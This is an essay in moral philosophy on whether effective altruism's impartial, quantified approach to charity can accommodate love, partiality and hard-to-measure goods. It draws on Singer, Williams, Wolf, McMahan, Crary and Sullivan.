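# Effective Altruism and the Value of Partiality, Love and Inspiration

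## What effective altruism asks, and the two objections to it

Effective altruism is a movement and a way of thinking about charity. Its members use evidence and reason to find the best ways of helping others, then act on what they find. It grew out of moral philosophy at Oxford around 2010. Its members pay for malaria nets, campaign against factory farming, and work on pandemics and AI safety. They share a habit of comparing how much good different efforts do. One charity may do a hundred times as much good as another with the same money, and effective altruists think donors should care about that difference wherever the recipients live.

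Critics object on two grounds. Some say that people who weigh everyone equally lose sight of what parents, friends and lovers owe one another. Others say that people who compare charities by numbers will miss what is hard to quantify, such as the beauty of a building or the example of a brave life. Writers on both sides often treat these objections as one, though a person can accept either and reject the other.

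### From the drowning child to a definition

The Australian philosopher Peter Singer published the argument behind the movement in 1972, in an essay called "Famine, Affluence, and Morality". Someone walking past a shallow pond sees a small child drowning. Wading in will muddy their clothes. Nearly everyone agrees that they ought to wade in anyway, and Singer looked for the principle behind that agreement:

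1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If people can prevent something bad without giving up anything of comparable moral importance, they ought to do it.
3. By giving to relief agencies, people in rich countries can prevent such suffering and death without giving up anything comparable.
4. So they ought to give.

Singer held that neither distance nor the number of other people who could help makes a moral difference, and the second premise mentions neither. On this premise, people should keep giving until one more gift would cause them or their dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer also offered a weaker premise, which requires people to act only when they would give up nothing morally significant. He thought that even this premise would change how the rich live.

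Much depends on what counts as "of comparable moral importance". The walker at the pond loses some clean clothes. A father choosing between his daughter's violin lessons and a gift to a malaria charity would lose something different by giving. The pond case doesn't settle whether he may, because she is his daughter, give her lessons more weight than a bystander would.

For decades, more people read the argument than acted on it. In 2009 Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, founded Giving What We Can with William MacAskill, then a graduate student. Its members pledge to give at least a tenth of their income, for the rest of their lives, to the organisations they believe do the most good. In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it* (2026), a post on his newsletter, Singer says his pond example helped inspire the Oxford students who began the movement. In *The Definition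 of Effective Altruism*, MacAskill (2019) recounts that seventeen people chose the movement's name on 3 December 2011 while setting up the Centre for Effective Altruism.

MacAskill defines effective altruism as a project with two parts. The intellectual part is working out, from evidence and careful argument, how a fixed amount of money or time can do the most good. The practical part is using the answers to try to improve the world. The definition includes no claim about duty, and defenders of the movement use this to limit how much of a person's life it should govern. The maximising applies only to the resources someone has set aside for doing good, whether fifty dollars or half a salary.

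MacAskill adds that effective altruists understand the good, for now, "in impartial welfarist terms". Both adjectives matter for what follows.

Impartiality means giving equal weight to equal interests, whoever has them and wherever they live. In MacAskill's exact version, two outcomes containing the same people, finite in number, are equally good if the people in one can be paired one-to-one with people in the other who are exactly as well off. *Effective Altruism* (Pummer and MacAskill 2019) gives an example with three people. In one outcome Anya has 1 unit of well-being, Basilio has 10 and Chloe has 100. In the other Chloe has 1, Anya has 10 and Basilio has 100. Impartially considered, neither outcome is better. The condition compares only outcomes with the same pattern of well-being, so someone who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off can accept it.

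Suppose that Chloe has a brother. He can agree that the two outcomes are equally good and still have a reason to hope for and work toward the first. Philosophers call this an agent-relative reason because it applies to him and not to everyone. Whether such reasons exist, and how strong they are, is a separate question from how good the outcomes are.

Welfarism is the view that only well-being has value in itself. To a welfarist, a painting has only instrumental value, meaning that it matters as a means to improving lives. If someone thinks the painting would be worth having even if it improved no one's life, they believe it has intrinsic value. MacAskill treats welfarism as a working assumption that effective altruists could drop.

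Consequentialism is the view that only outcomes make acts right. It is often combined with welfarism, but a person can hold one view without the other. G. E. Moore, an English philosopher of the early twentieth century, was a consequentialist who thought beauty good in itself, and someone who thinks that only well-being has value may still think it wrong to break a promise just to produce a little more of it. Gabriel, in *Effective Altruism and Its Critics*, distinguishes a thin version of effective altruism, on which people should do the most good they can with a substantial part of their spare resources, from a thick version that adds a largely welfarist view of value, a broadly consequentialist view of action, and a reliance on tools such as cost-effectiveness analysis. Gabriel grants that not every member holds all of the thick version but thinks it explains many of the movement's judgements.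 The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Core EA principles* puts the movement between the two versions, because it says members care "principally", but not exclusively, about outcomes when they help others.

### What equal weight does to a gift

Effective altruists apply arithmetic to beneficence, the part of morality concerned with doing good for others. GiveWell, which researches charities for donors, supplies much of that arithmetic. According to GiveWell (2026), it directed $427 million to programmes in the year to January 2026, and expects the grants aimed chiefly at preventing deaths to save 86,000 lives. Its current cost-effectiveness estimates, averaged over grants from 2022 to 2024, range from $3,500 per life saved for vitamin A supplements to $5,500 for malaria nets (GiveWell 2021, updated November 2025). Most children who receive a net would have lived without it. A net costs about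 $6 to deliver, so on these figures it takes roughly nine hundred nets to save a life.

Suppose a donor has $11,000. Spent on nets, it saves two lives. Spent on a safety programme at home that saves one life for every $1 million, it saves an expected 0.011 lives, which is about a one in ninety chance of saving somebody. According to *Effective altruism in depth*, the movement's current introduction, governments in countries like the US and UK typically spend more than $1 million to save a life. If the donor counts everyone equally, the nets do about 182 times as much good. The opportunity cost of the gift at home, meaning the good the money would have done in its best alternative use, is two lives.

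How much of this result depends on counting everyone equally? Let the donor count a compatriot's life as *w* times a foreigner's. The gift at home then wins only if

*w* × (11,000 ÷ 1,000,000) > 11,000 ÷ 5,500,

that is, only if *w* is greater than about 182. A donor who thinks a compatriot matters ten times as much as a stranger abroad should still buy nets. Now change the example, and let the programme at home save a life for $50,000, an invented figure. The threshold falls to about 9, and the same donor should give at home. So strict impartiality decides the choice only when the two prices are fairly close. When they are far apart, a moderately partial donor and an impartial one will write the same cheque, and critics of impartiality who leave this out overstate how much the movement's advice on global poverty rests on it. The sum has its own limit, though. Many parents would refuse to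 name any value of *w* for their own child.

The inputs to this division are also uncertain. The $1 million is what governments will pay, and some programmes in rich countries surely save lives for less. Pummer and MacAskill compare an older GiveWell figure of $3,500 with $9.5 million for the US government, which would put the threshold near 2,700. The average cost of saving a life also differs from the cost for the next gift. In one GiveWell example, the first $1 million of nets goes where malaria is worst and saves a life for every $5,000, while the next $2 million goes to places with less malaria and saves one for every $8,000. The average is about $6,700, but someone who gives late pays $8,000, which would put the threshold in the example above at 125. This difference matters more as funding grows. Reid (2026), in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for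 2027–2028*, announced that sum on behalf of the foundation Coefficient Giving and acknowledged that more funding lowers what each extra dollar achieves.

Lives saved are only one measure of benefit. Health economists often use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY), a year of life weighted by health, from 0 for death to 1 for full health. A treatment that raises someone's health from 0.6 to 0.9 for ten years yields 3 QALYs, and one that gives a dying patient two more years at 0.5 yields 1. This common unit lets a funder compare a cure for blindness with a vaccine, but the funder has to decide how bad blindness is. GiveWell faces the same problem when it compares averting a death with raising a family's income. It uses "moral weights", which draw partly on a survey of people similar to those its programmes reach, and GiveWell (2017) describes inputs of this kind as subjective judgements that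 donors may reasonably reject.

The arithmetic also doesn't settle how donors should feel about the people they pass over. Someone may be sure that nets were the right choice and still think they owe some regret to the patients of the clinic they didn't fund. Philosophers call this a moral remainder.

### What the movement says about special concern

Partiality means giving extra weight to particular people, groups or projects because of one's own relation to them. The relation sometimes creates a duty, called a special obligation, such as a parent's duty to feed a child, and sometimes only a permission. A woman who spends a free evening with an old friend instead of raising money for famine relief may have had no duty to see the friend. Philosophers who think she did nothing wrong often appeal to a personal prerogative, a permission to give one's own life and attachments more weight than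 they have from an impartial view.

Effective altruists have accepted some of this in print. *What is effective altruism?*, the introduction that the movement adopted in 2022, includes a principle of "impartial altruism". The introduction accepts that special concern for relatives, friends or a person's own nation comes easily and is reasonable, but under the principle, people trying to do the most good they can should count everybody's interests equally. *Four values at the heart of effective altruism* (2022), a post by the same author for the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, goes a little further and calls special concern "reasonable and good".

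The movement's introduction no longer includes the sentence. The principle in *Effective altruism in depth* is now called just "Impartiality", and it rules out giving people extra weight "solely because they are similar to us or geographically close". Read strictly, this doesn't rule out giving family extra weight, since a father's relationship with his daughter involves more than similarity and proximity. The Centre for Effective Altruism limits the principle differently, applying it only to "the resources we choose to devote to altruism".

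The movement's spokespeople don't tell parents to treat their children as strangers. They also don't say why special concern is reasonable or how far it extends, and the list in the 2022 version ranged from friends to a nation. If special concern rests on a special obligation, it binds people before they decide how much to devote to altruism, but if it is only a concession to human weakness, a better person would have less of it.

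Which of these an effective altruist should say depends partly on the distinction between a standard of rightness, which is an account of what makes an act right, and a decision procedure, which is a way of deciding what to do. The two need not match. Someone trying to fall asleep succeeds only by sleeping, but thinking hard about sleep is a poor way to get there. Similarly, a consequentialist can hold that visiting a sick friend is right because of the good it does, and also that the visitor should think about the friend, not the total good. A critic who shows that calculating would spoil the visit has found a fault in calculation as a decision procedure, but needs another argument to show that the standard is wrong.

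### Two objections, held apart

MacAskill's definition excludes two kinds of view, each corresponding to one of the objections. The first gives more weight to some people's well-being, such as that of one's fellow citizens. The second holds that art or biodiversity has value in itself.

The objection from love concerns the first exclusion. Its defenders say that a relationship gives a person reasons that no impartial ranking of outcomes includes. This objection applies even when nothing is hard to measure. Suppose two boats capsize and a mother can reach only one of them. Her son is in one, and two children she has never met are in the other. All three would live equally long and healthy lives if rescued, so an impartial ranking favors saving the two. Someone who thinks she should save her son, or at least may, is not objecting to how the outcomes are measured.

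The objection from measurement concerns goods such as inspiration. An act, a work or a person has inspirational value by moving others to admire, hope or act. This objection doesn't depend on love, so it applies even to givers with no personal attachments. Suppose the trustees of a foundation are choosing between malaria nets in one country and the restoration of a ruined concert hall in another. They know no one in either country and count everyone equally. They can estimate how many deaths the nets would prevent, but they have no good estimate of what the hall would do for the people who hear music in it over the next century, or for the child who takes up the cello because of one evening there. They may suspect that the nets come out ahead partly because deaths are easier to count. Gabriel calls this general fault "quantification bias". GiveWell concedes part of the point. Its main model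 covers only direct or easily measurable effects, and it uses rough percentage adjustments for many of the others.

The trustees' worry can take a milder or a more radical form. In the milder form, the hall matters because it makes lives go better, and the spreadsheet leaves out some of that benefit. A welfarist can agree and ask for a better spreadsheet. In the more radical form, better data will not help, because the music has intrinsic value or because music and survival are incommensurable, meaning that they can't be measured on a common scale. The dispute over donations to rebuild Notre-Dame after the 2019 fire has involved both forms.

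Answering one objection may not answer the other. Even if economists could perfectly measure everything a concert hall does for people, the mother would still have the same reason to go to her son. And if every effective altruist agreed that she had that reason, the trustees would be no better able to compare the hall with the nets.

Donors often have both objections in mind at once. A woman who gives every year to the hospice where her mother died may do so out of loyalty to her mother and the nurses, or because she believes a gentle death has a value that no one has managed to measure in QALYs. One way to find out is to ask whether she would be as willing to support an equally good hospice in a city she has never visited. If she would, her reason has to do with the good itself and how people measure it. Otherwise, it has to do with her connection to that particular hospice.

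## The argument that love gives reasons impartial thinking cannot supply

Philosophers who defend the mother at the two boats accept that her son's life is worth no more than either of the others, but they think she has a reason to save him that does not apply to the other children. Much of the modern case for this comes from the English philosopher Bernard Williams, who in the 1970s and 1980s attacked utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one that produces the most well-being, whoever gets it. Williams died in 2003, before effective altruism existed, but its philosophical critics have relied heavily on his work.

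### One thought too many

Williams took his best-known example from the American legal philosopher Charles Fried. In 1970 Fried argued that nobody may prefer one person's interests merely because of who that person is. This seemed to require a man who could save only one of two drowning people, at no risk to himself, to treat them equally, perhaps by flipping a coin, even if one was his wife. Fried thought this absurd, so he looked for an impartial excuse for saving her. As Daniel Callcut reconstructs his argument, impartiality doesn't settle which of two people in equal danger to save, so the man may choose on the basis of the chance fact that he is married to one of them, which is no more unfair than a lottery.

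Williams thought the mistake was to look for an excuse at all. *Integration and Authority* (Smyth, 2018) quotes his remark that the man's wife might have hoped that his "motivating thought, fully spelled out", would be that it was his wife. If he also needs the thought that husbands are permitted to save their wives in such situations, he has "one thought too many". Smyth imagines the wife in the water remembering that her husband was reading Kantian moral philosophy at breakfast, seeing him balance a coin on his thumb, and concluding that he has never loved her.

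For Williams, the extra thought matters even if the husband saves his wife anyway, because part of caring about someone is finding that one simply has to do certain things for them. He called this practical necessity. If the husband had to check whether he was allowed to save her before going into the water, his wife could reasonably doubt how much he cared about her.

This example has one life on each side, so a strict utilitarian counts the two outcomes as equal and has no objection to saving the wife. Showing that love ever outweighs a better total would take a case like the two boats. Williams's argument is about the husband's motives and the kind of person he is.

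Smyth wants to save the argument but finds two mistakes in it. First, Williams concentrated on what the husband thinks as he acts, but a moral theorist needn't ask anyone to think about permissibility in an emergency, and could advise people to cultivate good instincts. Second, Williams seemed to object to any theoretical justification of the rescue, but anyone who calls the man a good husband should be able to explain why. Smyth therefore separates the justification problem of explaining why the husband is right from the integration problem of showing how that explanation could fit into his own thinking. A theory might solve the justification problem and still give him reasons that clash with what he thinks about his marriage.

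Consequentialists often reply that integration doesn't matter, because they offer a standard of rightness, not a decision procedure. The philosopher Peter Railton developed an influential version of this reply. Smyth argues that Kantians can't easily use it, because Kant held that the authority of morality comes from the agent's own reasoning. If Smyth is right, the objection is a bigger problem for Kantians than for the consequentialists whom critics of effective altruism usually target.

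### A reason to live, a visit and a saint

Williams had another argument, and it does concern what people should do. It runs roughly like this:

1. Most people have a few projects and attachments that give them their reason to go on living. These differ from ordinary desires, such as wanting a good dinner, which a person has only on the assumption that they will be alive.
2. A utilitarian must treat even these as some satisfactions among many and give them up whenever doing so would produce a better total.
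3. Someone who gave them up would lose the interest in life on which all their other concerns depend, including any concern for morality.
4. So it is unreasonable to demand that they do it.

The third step is doubtful as a general claim. Some people recover from losing what they lived for, and some find a reason to live in helping strangers. Even if the argument works, it protects only commitments that run very deep in a person's life, such as a father's bond with his daughter and perhaps a composer's music, but not most of what either of them buys. A donor who pledges a tenth of a good salary will rarely come close to sacrificing such commitments. Singer's stronger premise sets no such limit, and it could well require sacrifices that Williams thought nobody could reasonably demand.

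Philosophers still disagree about what Williams's objection was. Marshall (2025), in a master's thesis, argues that readers have misread it as a complaint that morality asks too much. On Marshall's reading, Williams objects that utilitarians have to disregard their own ethical judgements about their projects and relationships, and he does not extend this objection to people's other private desires. *Against commitment* accepts that utilitarianism is incompatible with commitment in Williams's sense, but recommends giving up commitment, partly because holding on to it risks alienating people from one another.

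In *The schizophrenia of modern ethical theories*, Michael Stocker (1976) describes a patient who is bored and restless after a long illness. Smith has crossed town to visit, and the patient thanks him warmly for being such a good friend. Smith protests that he only does what he thinks is his duty. The patient first takes this for modesty, then realises that Smith means it. Smith may have come because he knew of nobody who needed cheering up more or would be easier to cheer up, which an effective altruist would recognise as a judgement of cost-effectiveness.

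Stocker concluded that modern ethical theorists face a dilemma. If people act for the sake of what the theories call valuable, they lose goods such as friendship, which requires acting for the friend's sake. If they act for the friend's sake, their motives no longer match their values, a split he called schizophrenia.

Smith's visit was kind, but the patient can fairly complain about Smith's motive. That complaint depends on the patient having believed that they were friends. Parents whose child sleeps under a donated net have no such belief about the donor, and most of them would want the net whether the donor bought it out of duty, pity or an interest in data. So Stocker's example gives donors a reason not to treat their friends as beneficiaries, but no reason to choose a different charity.

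In "Moral Saints" (1982), the American philosopher Susan Wolf considers whole lives rather than single acts. *Susan Wolf's "Moral Saints"*, a teaching essay from the University of Notre Dame's God and the Good Life, reprints much of the argument. Wolf defines a moral saint as someone "whose every action is as morally good as possible". She distinguishes the Loving Saint, who is happy when others are happy, from the Rational Saint, who wants what most people want and gives it up out of duty. Wolf was glad that neither she nor any of her closest friends was a saint of either kind. A saint who is always raising money for Oxfam is not reading Victorian novels, playing the oboe or working on his backhand. Nor could he cook duck pâté in pastry with an easy conscience, because nobody can show that this is the best use of the ingredients and labour. People who value fine cooking have decided "not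 to justify every activity against morally beneficial alternatives".

Wolf thought that morality differs from other obsessions because it demotes everything else in a person's life. This offers an answer to the objection that any obsession narrows a life, and that a saint is no worse off than a chess master. The chess master chooses chess over other pleasures, while the saint regards giving them up as compulsory. Wolf doubts that the Loving Saint can have loved fishing much if he cheerfully abandons his fishing trip.

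Some philosophers think Wolf described the moral saint badly. Adams (1984), in *Saints*, agrees that a life in which morality always came first would look dull, but explains this differently, and points out that actual saints, such as Francis of Assisi and Gandhi, were nothing like Wolf's. *Hip to Be Square*, a later reply, argues that Wolf makes non-moral values the whole of a well-rounded life. Even if Wolf is right, the argument is about what sort of person to be. Wolf left moral theory mostly alone and denied that the morally best life is always the best one to lead. A reader could accept all of this, make time for non-moral interests, and still spend the money set aside for charity on bed nets.

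### Where a loving reason comes from

None of these arguments explains why the mother's son should give her a reason that the other children don't. His qualities can't fully explain it, because a kinder and funnier boy in the other boat wouldn't give her a stronger reason. In *Improvisational Agency*, Bagley presents the puzzle that love should respond to something special about a person, but also value them as a particular individual and not as one of the many people with those qualities. In *The Ethics of Partiality*, Lange surveys the main accounts of what justifies special concern.

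One account bases the reasons love gives on the value of the loved person. Simon Keller, its best-known defender, thinks that a mother's reason to help her son is the son himself. Their relationship is only an enabler, a background condition that lets his value count as a reason for her in particular. This matches how love feels, since a mother in an emergency thinks about her son, not about motherhood. Keller finds it depressing to think that people acting out of love are systematically wrong about their reasons.

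David Velleman, an American philosopher, also starts from the person's own value, but he thinks every rational being has this value. To love someone is to be struck by that value in them, and people can manage this with only a few others. So love, on this view, doesn't rank the beloved above anyone. Velleman agrees that the husband in Williams's example should save his wife, but he attributes her priority to the commitments of their marriage. If the husband hesitates, Velleman thinks she should call out "What about us?" and not "What about me?"

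Niko Kolodny and Samuel Scheffler base special concern on the relationship. For Kolodny, to love someone is partly to value a history shared with them. This explains why a stranger with all the charms of a woman's son couldn't replace him, and why she should go on loving him if he loses them. Scheffler argues that valuing a relationship for its own sake already involves seeing it as a source of special reasons and duties. Critics object that a mother who acts for the sake of the relationship is attending to the wrong thing. Kolodny answers that she can value the relationship and still have her son at the centre of her attention.

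Harry Frankfurt thought that the reasons love gives come from the lover's will. To love someone, on his account, is to care about them for their own sake in a way that one can't simply decide to stop. He thought that his children were precious to him because he loved them, and that his love wasn't a response to some value he first noticed in them. He also went further than Williams on the drowning wife, suggesting that the right number of thoughts for the husband is none. The problem Lange raises for the related view that personal projects justify partiality also applies to Frankfurt's account. Someone who gets bored with the drums can stop playing them, but a father who gets bored with his daughter must still look after her, so his duty must depend on something besides his caring.

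An impartial thinker can ask whether any of these accounts contains a new reason. In the blog post *(Im)partiality* (2013), the utilitarian philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell wrote that an ideally impartial person would love strangers as deeply as most people love their families, and would resemble Jesus more than Mr Spock. A reader replied that he and his wife had raised a child, got through bad times and made promises to each other. He said this history gave him reasons to care about her that did not apply to Chappell, so it would be irrational to care about them equally. Chappell called this a much better case for partiality than any he had considered. But he suggested that a shared life might only reveal reasons to care about a person that everyone already had because of that person's value.

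It's hard to see what could settle whether love gives people new reasons or only helps them see reasons that everyone has. On Chappell's suggestion, a husband has no more reason than anyone else to look after his wife, but is better placed to see that reason. That fits poorly with promises, which give him a reason he didn't have before. The suggestion is more plausible as an account of the tenderness he feels than of what he owes. Lange thinks the wider debate about whether special obligations reduce to more basic duties has reached an impasse, because the two sides disagree about whether people's loving motives are any guide to their reasons.

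### A father with $11,000

The accounts lead to different advice about money. Suppose a father has $11,000 and a daughter who will soon go to college. The money would save two lives if he spent it on bed nets. He has also received a letter asking him to donate to the children's hospital that treated his daughter years ago.

If Kolodny and Scheffler are right, he may have special obligations to his daughter as well as permissions to favour her. Lange describes how much stronger such duties are than duties to strangers. A father might have to risk drowning to save his daughter when he wouldn't have to for someone else's. Her needs can come first even when a stranger's are somewhat more urgent. Some philosophers also think he may break other duties for her sake that he couldn't break for a stranger's. But college is much less urgent than a rescue from drowning, so he would have to work out what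 parents owe their children. They more plausibly owe them schooling than a car on their eighteenth birthday.

Keller's account gives the father a reason to pay for college that comes from his daughter alone. It has trouble explaining why he should pay for bed nets, because he has no relationship with the children who would sleep under them. If nothing enables their value to count for him, they may seem to have no claim on him, and Lange reports this as the main objection. Keller's defenders need a separate duty of beneficence to give him a reason to help those children. Velleman's account avoids the problem because the father knows that those children share the value he sees in his daughter. That gives him a reason not to spend all the money left after her fees on himself, though not a reason to neglect her.

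On Frankfurt's account, the answer depends on what the father loves. Loving his daughter gives him a reason to pay her fees. If he loved his sailing boat as wholeheartedly, he would have the same kind of reason to buy it a new mast. A man who loved the work of fighting malaria would have the same kind of reason to buy nets. No other account covers so many gifts, but Frankfurt's leaves outsiders with few reasons to offer a father who loves only the boat.

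Love is harder to use as a justification for giving to the hospital. Its next patients are other people's children, as unknown to the father as the children who need nets, and his daughter is already well. Neither her value nor his relationship with her gives him much reason to favor the hospital's patients. He may owe the nurses some gratitude, but any further reason would require something like Frankfurt's account and a love for the hospital itself.

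Scheffler also described what he called the distributive objection to special obligations. Suppose A, B and C owe one another the ordinary duties, and then A and B become friends. They now have the pleasures of friendship and a duty to put each other first, so C loses out whenever C's needs compete with theirs. People who already have rewarding relationships gain a further advantage over those who don't. Children with well-off parents are in A's position, and the children under the nets are in C's. A common reply is that friends owe each other more without owing anyone else less. This works for duties that demand little. But the father can spend his $11,000 only once, and if he spends it on fees, two children whom the nets would have saved will die. He may be justified, but defending him requires the stronger claim that his duty to his daughter comes first.

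### McMahan's reply

When effective altruism became well known, several reviewers used Williams's arguments against it. Amia Srinivasan, reviewing a book by MacAskill in 2015, wrote that a person should comfort a grieving friend "because it's your friend that is in distress", even if something else might do more good. John Gray, reviewing one by Singer, thought that a world in which people's attachments counted only as means to the general good would hardly be worth living in. McMahan (2016), an Oxford moral philosopher, answered them with some irritation in *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*. He thought the critics had repeated old objections to utilitarianism without defending them.

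McMahan's central argument is that these objections would also excuse killing. The critics think a person's attachments limit what morality can demand on behalf of strangers. Suppose they do, and I needn't save a stranger if it would mean losing something I care about deeply, because this life is mine. Now suppose that killing her would protect the same thing. It is still my life, and the thing matters to me just as much. So if these facts excuse me from saving her, McMahan argues, they should also excuse me from the duty not to kill her. Nobody accepts this, so attachments can't be a general exemption from moral duties.

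A partialist can answer that reasons of love compete with other reasons but don't cancel them. Let *s* be the strength of the reason to save a stranger, *k* the strength of the reason not to kill her, and *a* the strength of a reason of love. If *s* < *a* < *k*, a person may let the stranger die for the sake of love but may not kill her.

The inequality is only part of an answer. Suppose the father's daughter is dying, and treatment costing $5,500 would save her. Most people think he may pay for it, though spending the money on nets would have saved a stranger's life. They also think he may not kill a stranger to get her a new heart. One stranger dies in each case, and he loves his daughter equally in both, so the partialist has to explain why *k* is so much greater than *s*. The natural explanation is that killing the stranger violates the stranger's rights, while failing to save her usually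 doesn't. Common sense supports this distinction, but most consequentialists reject it, and Shelly Kagan raised the same difficulty for Scheffler's personal prerogative. McMahan's argument therefore shows that a partialist cannot rely on love alone, but must also believe that killing is worse than letting die.

Some partialists hold that a parent may sometimes harm a stranger to get something their child badly needs, even when harming him for another stranger's sake would be wrong. They already accept part of what McMahan's argument implies, so they need to explain where this permission ends.

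Another reply to McMahan relies on Marshall's interpretation of Williams. If Williams meant that a person's ethical judgement about a friendship already gives them reasons, and wasn't asking for relief from heavy demands, then McMahan has refuted a claim that Williams never made. On this reading, friendship would rarely give people reasons to murder, because few people's ethical judgements favour it. But some gangsters think that loyalty to the family requires murder, so the partialist again needs an independent rule against killing to answer them.

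McMahan also pointed out that the case for giving doesn't depend on utilitarianism. Singer's 1972 essay and Peter Unger's later book *Living High and Letting Die* both begin with ordinary convictions about rescue, and neither requires readers to give everyone's well-being equal weight. This seems right, and it matters more for charity than the argument about killing does. In *Getting Good*, Harry Levov (2026) recalls that when he first heard the pond story he had the usual doubt, wondering whether he was really supposed to send money to someone far away "with whom I have no connection". But the walker has no connection with the child in the pond until he sees her. Love can explain why a father pays his daughter's fees before he buys bed nets for strangers, but not why someone should save a nearby stranger rather than a distant one, or keep money that nobody he loves needs.

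A partialist who wants to resist Singer must therefore object to something else. One option, which requires no appeal to love, is to reject the step from one rescue to a general rule. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bernard Williams* describes Singer's argument as a classic example of moving from a particular obligation to rescue this child now to an obligation to rescue every dying child anywhere.

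### Love as a way of seeing

Crary (2021), in *Against 'Effective Altruism'*, thinks that McMahan and Singer answered the wrong objection. They took Williams to be urging people to protect their own integrity even if that meant acting wrongly, and dismissed this as self-indulgent. Crary objects instead that the detached point of view makes people worse at recognising what matters. She draws on the Oxford philosophers Elizabeth Anscombe, Philippa Foot and Iris Murdoch. In the tradition she takes from them, values belong to the world, but only someone with the right sensibility can see them. On this view, a person who sets aside feelings and attachments in order to judge fairly may become unable to judge well, and will tend to read into morality whatever they already favoured.

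Crary concludes that effective altruists are confused when they talk about doing "the most good". She follows Foot, who thought that benevolence is one moral aim among others, such as giving people what they are owed. Suppose a man repays a debt to someone well off when the money would have helped a beggar more. An effective altruist might say that he acted rightly but produced a worse result. Crary thinks that if he was right to repay it, the result was not morally worse in any sense.

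This criticism, unlike Stocker's, does apply to charities. Crary looks at the 2019 ratings from Animal Charity Evaluators, a group inspired by effective altruism. Six of the eight farmed-animal charities it recommended worked mainly on improving welfare within industrial farming. Crary thinks the evaluators' methods favour short-term results that are easy to detect, and so undervalue, for example, vegan groups that work through churches and local markets in Black and Brown neighbourhoods in the United States. The evaluators did say they were more confident in their estimates for welfare reforms than in those for changing the whole system.

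But Crary's argument doesn't really defend partiality. A donor could follow her advice, learn to see what the church groups achieve, and then fund them out of equal concern for every animal. Her argument also allows much of the arithmetic used to compare charities. She accepts that when people are acting benevolently it makes sense to talk about better and worse states of affairs. So if two charities deliver the same nets to similar villages and one charges twice as much, she has given no reason to pay the higher price. Her objection is strongest when a donor has to choose between helping people and securing what others owe them, such as between funding a clinic and funding a campaign for land rights.

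In *The limits of quantified compassion*, Martin Foltin (2026) argues that effective altruists treat people as purely rational agents, and therefore miss the complexity of human motives and the intrinsic moral value of relationships, labelling both as cognitive biases. He wants moral reasoning to draw on emotion, social context and political participation as well as calculation.

Foltin's charge is unfair as a description of the movement's stated view of family life, because its spokespeople have accepted special concern for family and friends. It better fits the movement's advice on choosing charities. Effective altruists urge donors not to follow their passions or favour causes they are personally attached to, and people could easily take this to mean that attachment is a kind of error.

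Partiality is sometimes a bias. A father who believes that a hospital must be among the best in the country just because it treated his daughter has made a mistake about hospitals. Lange notes that some philosophers think friendship can require a little of this bias, such as being slow to believe bad things about a friend, but few would extend it to comparing survival rates. Suppose instead that the father knows the hospital is average and that his donation would save two lives if spent on bed nets, but gives to the hospital out of gratitude. He has no false beliefs. An effective altruist who thinks he chose badly has to argue that gratitude was too weak a reason to outweigh two lives, and calling it a bias doesn't show that.

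## The argument that love attends to each person and does not add people up

Some critics of effective altruism would not defend the father who gives to the hospital out of gratitude. They think people should love strangers too, including families on another continent, but they object to how effective altruists care about them. In their view, a donor who picks a charity by its cost per death prevented treats strangers as a quantity and loves none of them. Effective altruists can't answer this objection by allowing special concern for family, because these critics aren't asking for it.

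### The Samaritan's two coins

When the philosopher Lara Buchak first heard about effective altruism, she assumed it was a Christian movement, because its members seemed to be trying to love their neighbours or to follow Jesus's advice to a rich man to sell his possessions and give the money to the poor. But many Christians were suspicious of it, she recalls in her foreword to *Effective Altruism and Religion* (2022), edited by Roser, Riedener and Huppenbauer. She often heard the worry that people who try to save the most lives per dollar treat humanity as a mass to weigh and measure, and so have no room to love a neighbour as an individual made in the image of God, who deserves attention whatever it costs to help him. Buchak reports this worry without endorsing it. She thinks the two groups have a lot in common, including the belief that people outside one's own circle should matter much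 more than they usually do.

Meghan Sullivan, a philosopher at the University of Notre Dame, bases her moral theory, the Love Ethic, on the parable of the Good Samaritan. Robbers leave a man half dead on the road from Jerusalem to Jericho. A priest walks past him, and so does a Levite, a man who served in the temple. A Samaritan, who belongs to a different people, takes him to an inn, sits up with him all night and leaves the innkeeper two silver coins. In *Gut-wrenching love* (2025), an essay for The Conversation, Sullivan notes that the Greek verb for what the Samaritan felt means roughly that his guts churned. She thinks people can feel this for anyone, so her view differs greatly from the Christian idea of an order of love.

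This view of love is also very different from Aristotle's. He thought that a friend is a second self, but that this kind of love requires two people of similar virtue who can love each other, so loving a stranger makes no sense. In *The Samaritan*, a 2026 lecture at Oxford, Sullivan keeps the idea of a second self but bases the connection on vulnerability. In *The three laws of love, and how to follow them*, she starts from the claim that people matter simply because they exist, and suggests imagining a stranger as one's own parent or best friend. She doesn't think this requires anyone to give up all their own projects.

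The Love Ethic mostly requires attention. In another of the Oxford lectures, *The Road to Jericho*, Sullivan distinguishes being interruptible, which means putting a person ahead of a task, from looking again at someone one has seen only as a type. She thinks people who walk past have often failed to notice and are not heartless. She discusses a Princeton experiment by the psychologists John Darley and Daniel Batson, in which theology students on their way to give a talk passed a man slumped in a doorway. Few of those in a great hurry stopped. The experiment supports her view of attention, but it is also a reason to worry about relying on attention, since the man's chances of getting help depended on whether a student was running late.

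Sullivan applies this to charity in *A philosopher's guide to caring deeply*, arguing that people who give money online without knowing anything about those they help, or seeing them as individuals with dignity, are failing in their most important moral obligations. In Sullivan's view, people should first try to become someone who can respond to need, and only then calculate what a donation does.

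Sullivan herself raises the objection that the Samaritan could have spent his coins on making the road safer for many other travellers. The coins were a lot of money (she has put them at two days' pay and at about a week's). In the fourth of her Wilde Lectures in Natural and Comparative Religion, she uses the Levite as a stand-in for people who reason about philanthropy in this way. She replies that they make mistaken assumptions about control and attention. She argues that vulnerability and closeness should have a place in giving, but she rejects the usual defences of partiality in virtue ethics. She calls her alternative Affective Altruism.

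The Levite is a poor stand-in for the effective altruist, because he didn't pass by in order to do more good elsewhere. A fairer comparison would be a fourth traveller who leaves the man in the ditch and spends two denarii on a guard who prevents five murders. Philosophers have argued about a similar choice for half a century.

### Ten miners now or twenty later

Suppose a cave-in traps ten miners. Rescuing them will use up the budget for safety devices, and without the devices twenty other miners will die in later accidents where nobody can reach them. Charles Fried, who also devised the drowning-wife example that Bernard Williams made famous, discussed a case like this in 1970. He thought society should buy the devices and be willing to tell the trapped miners so to their faces.

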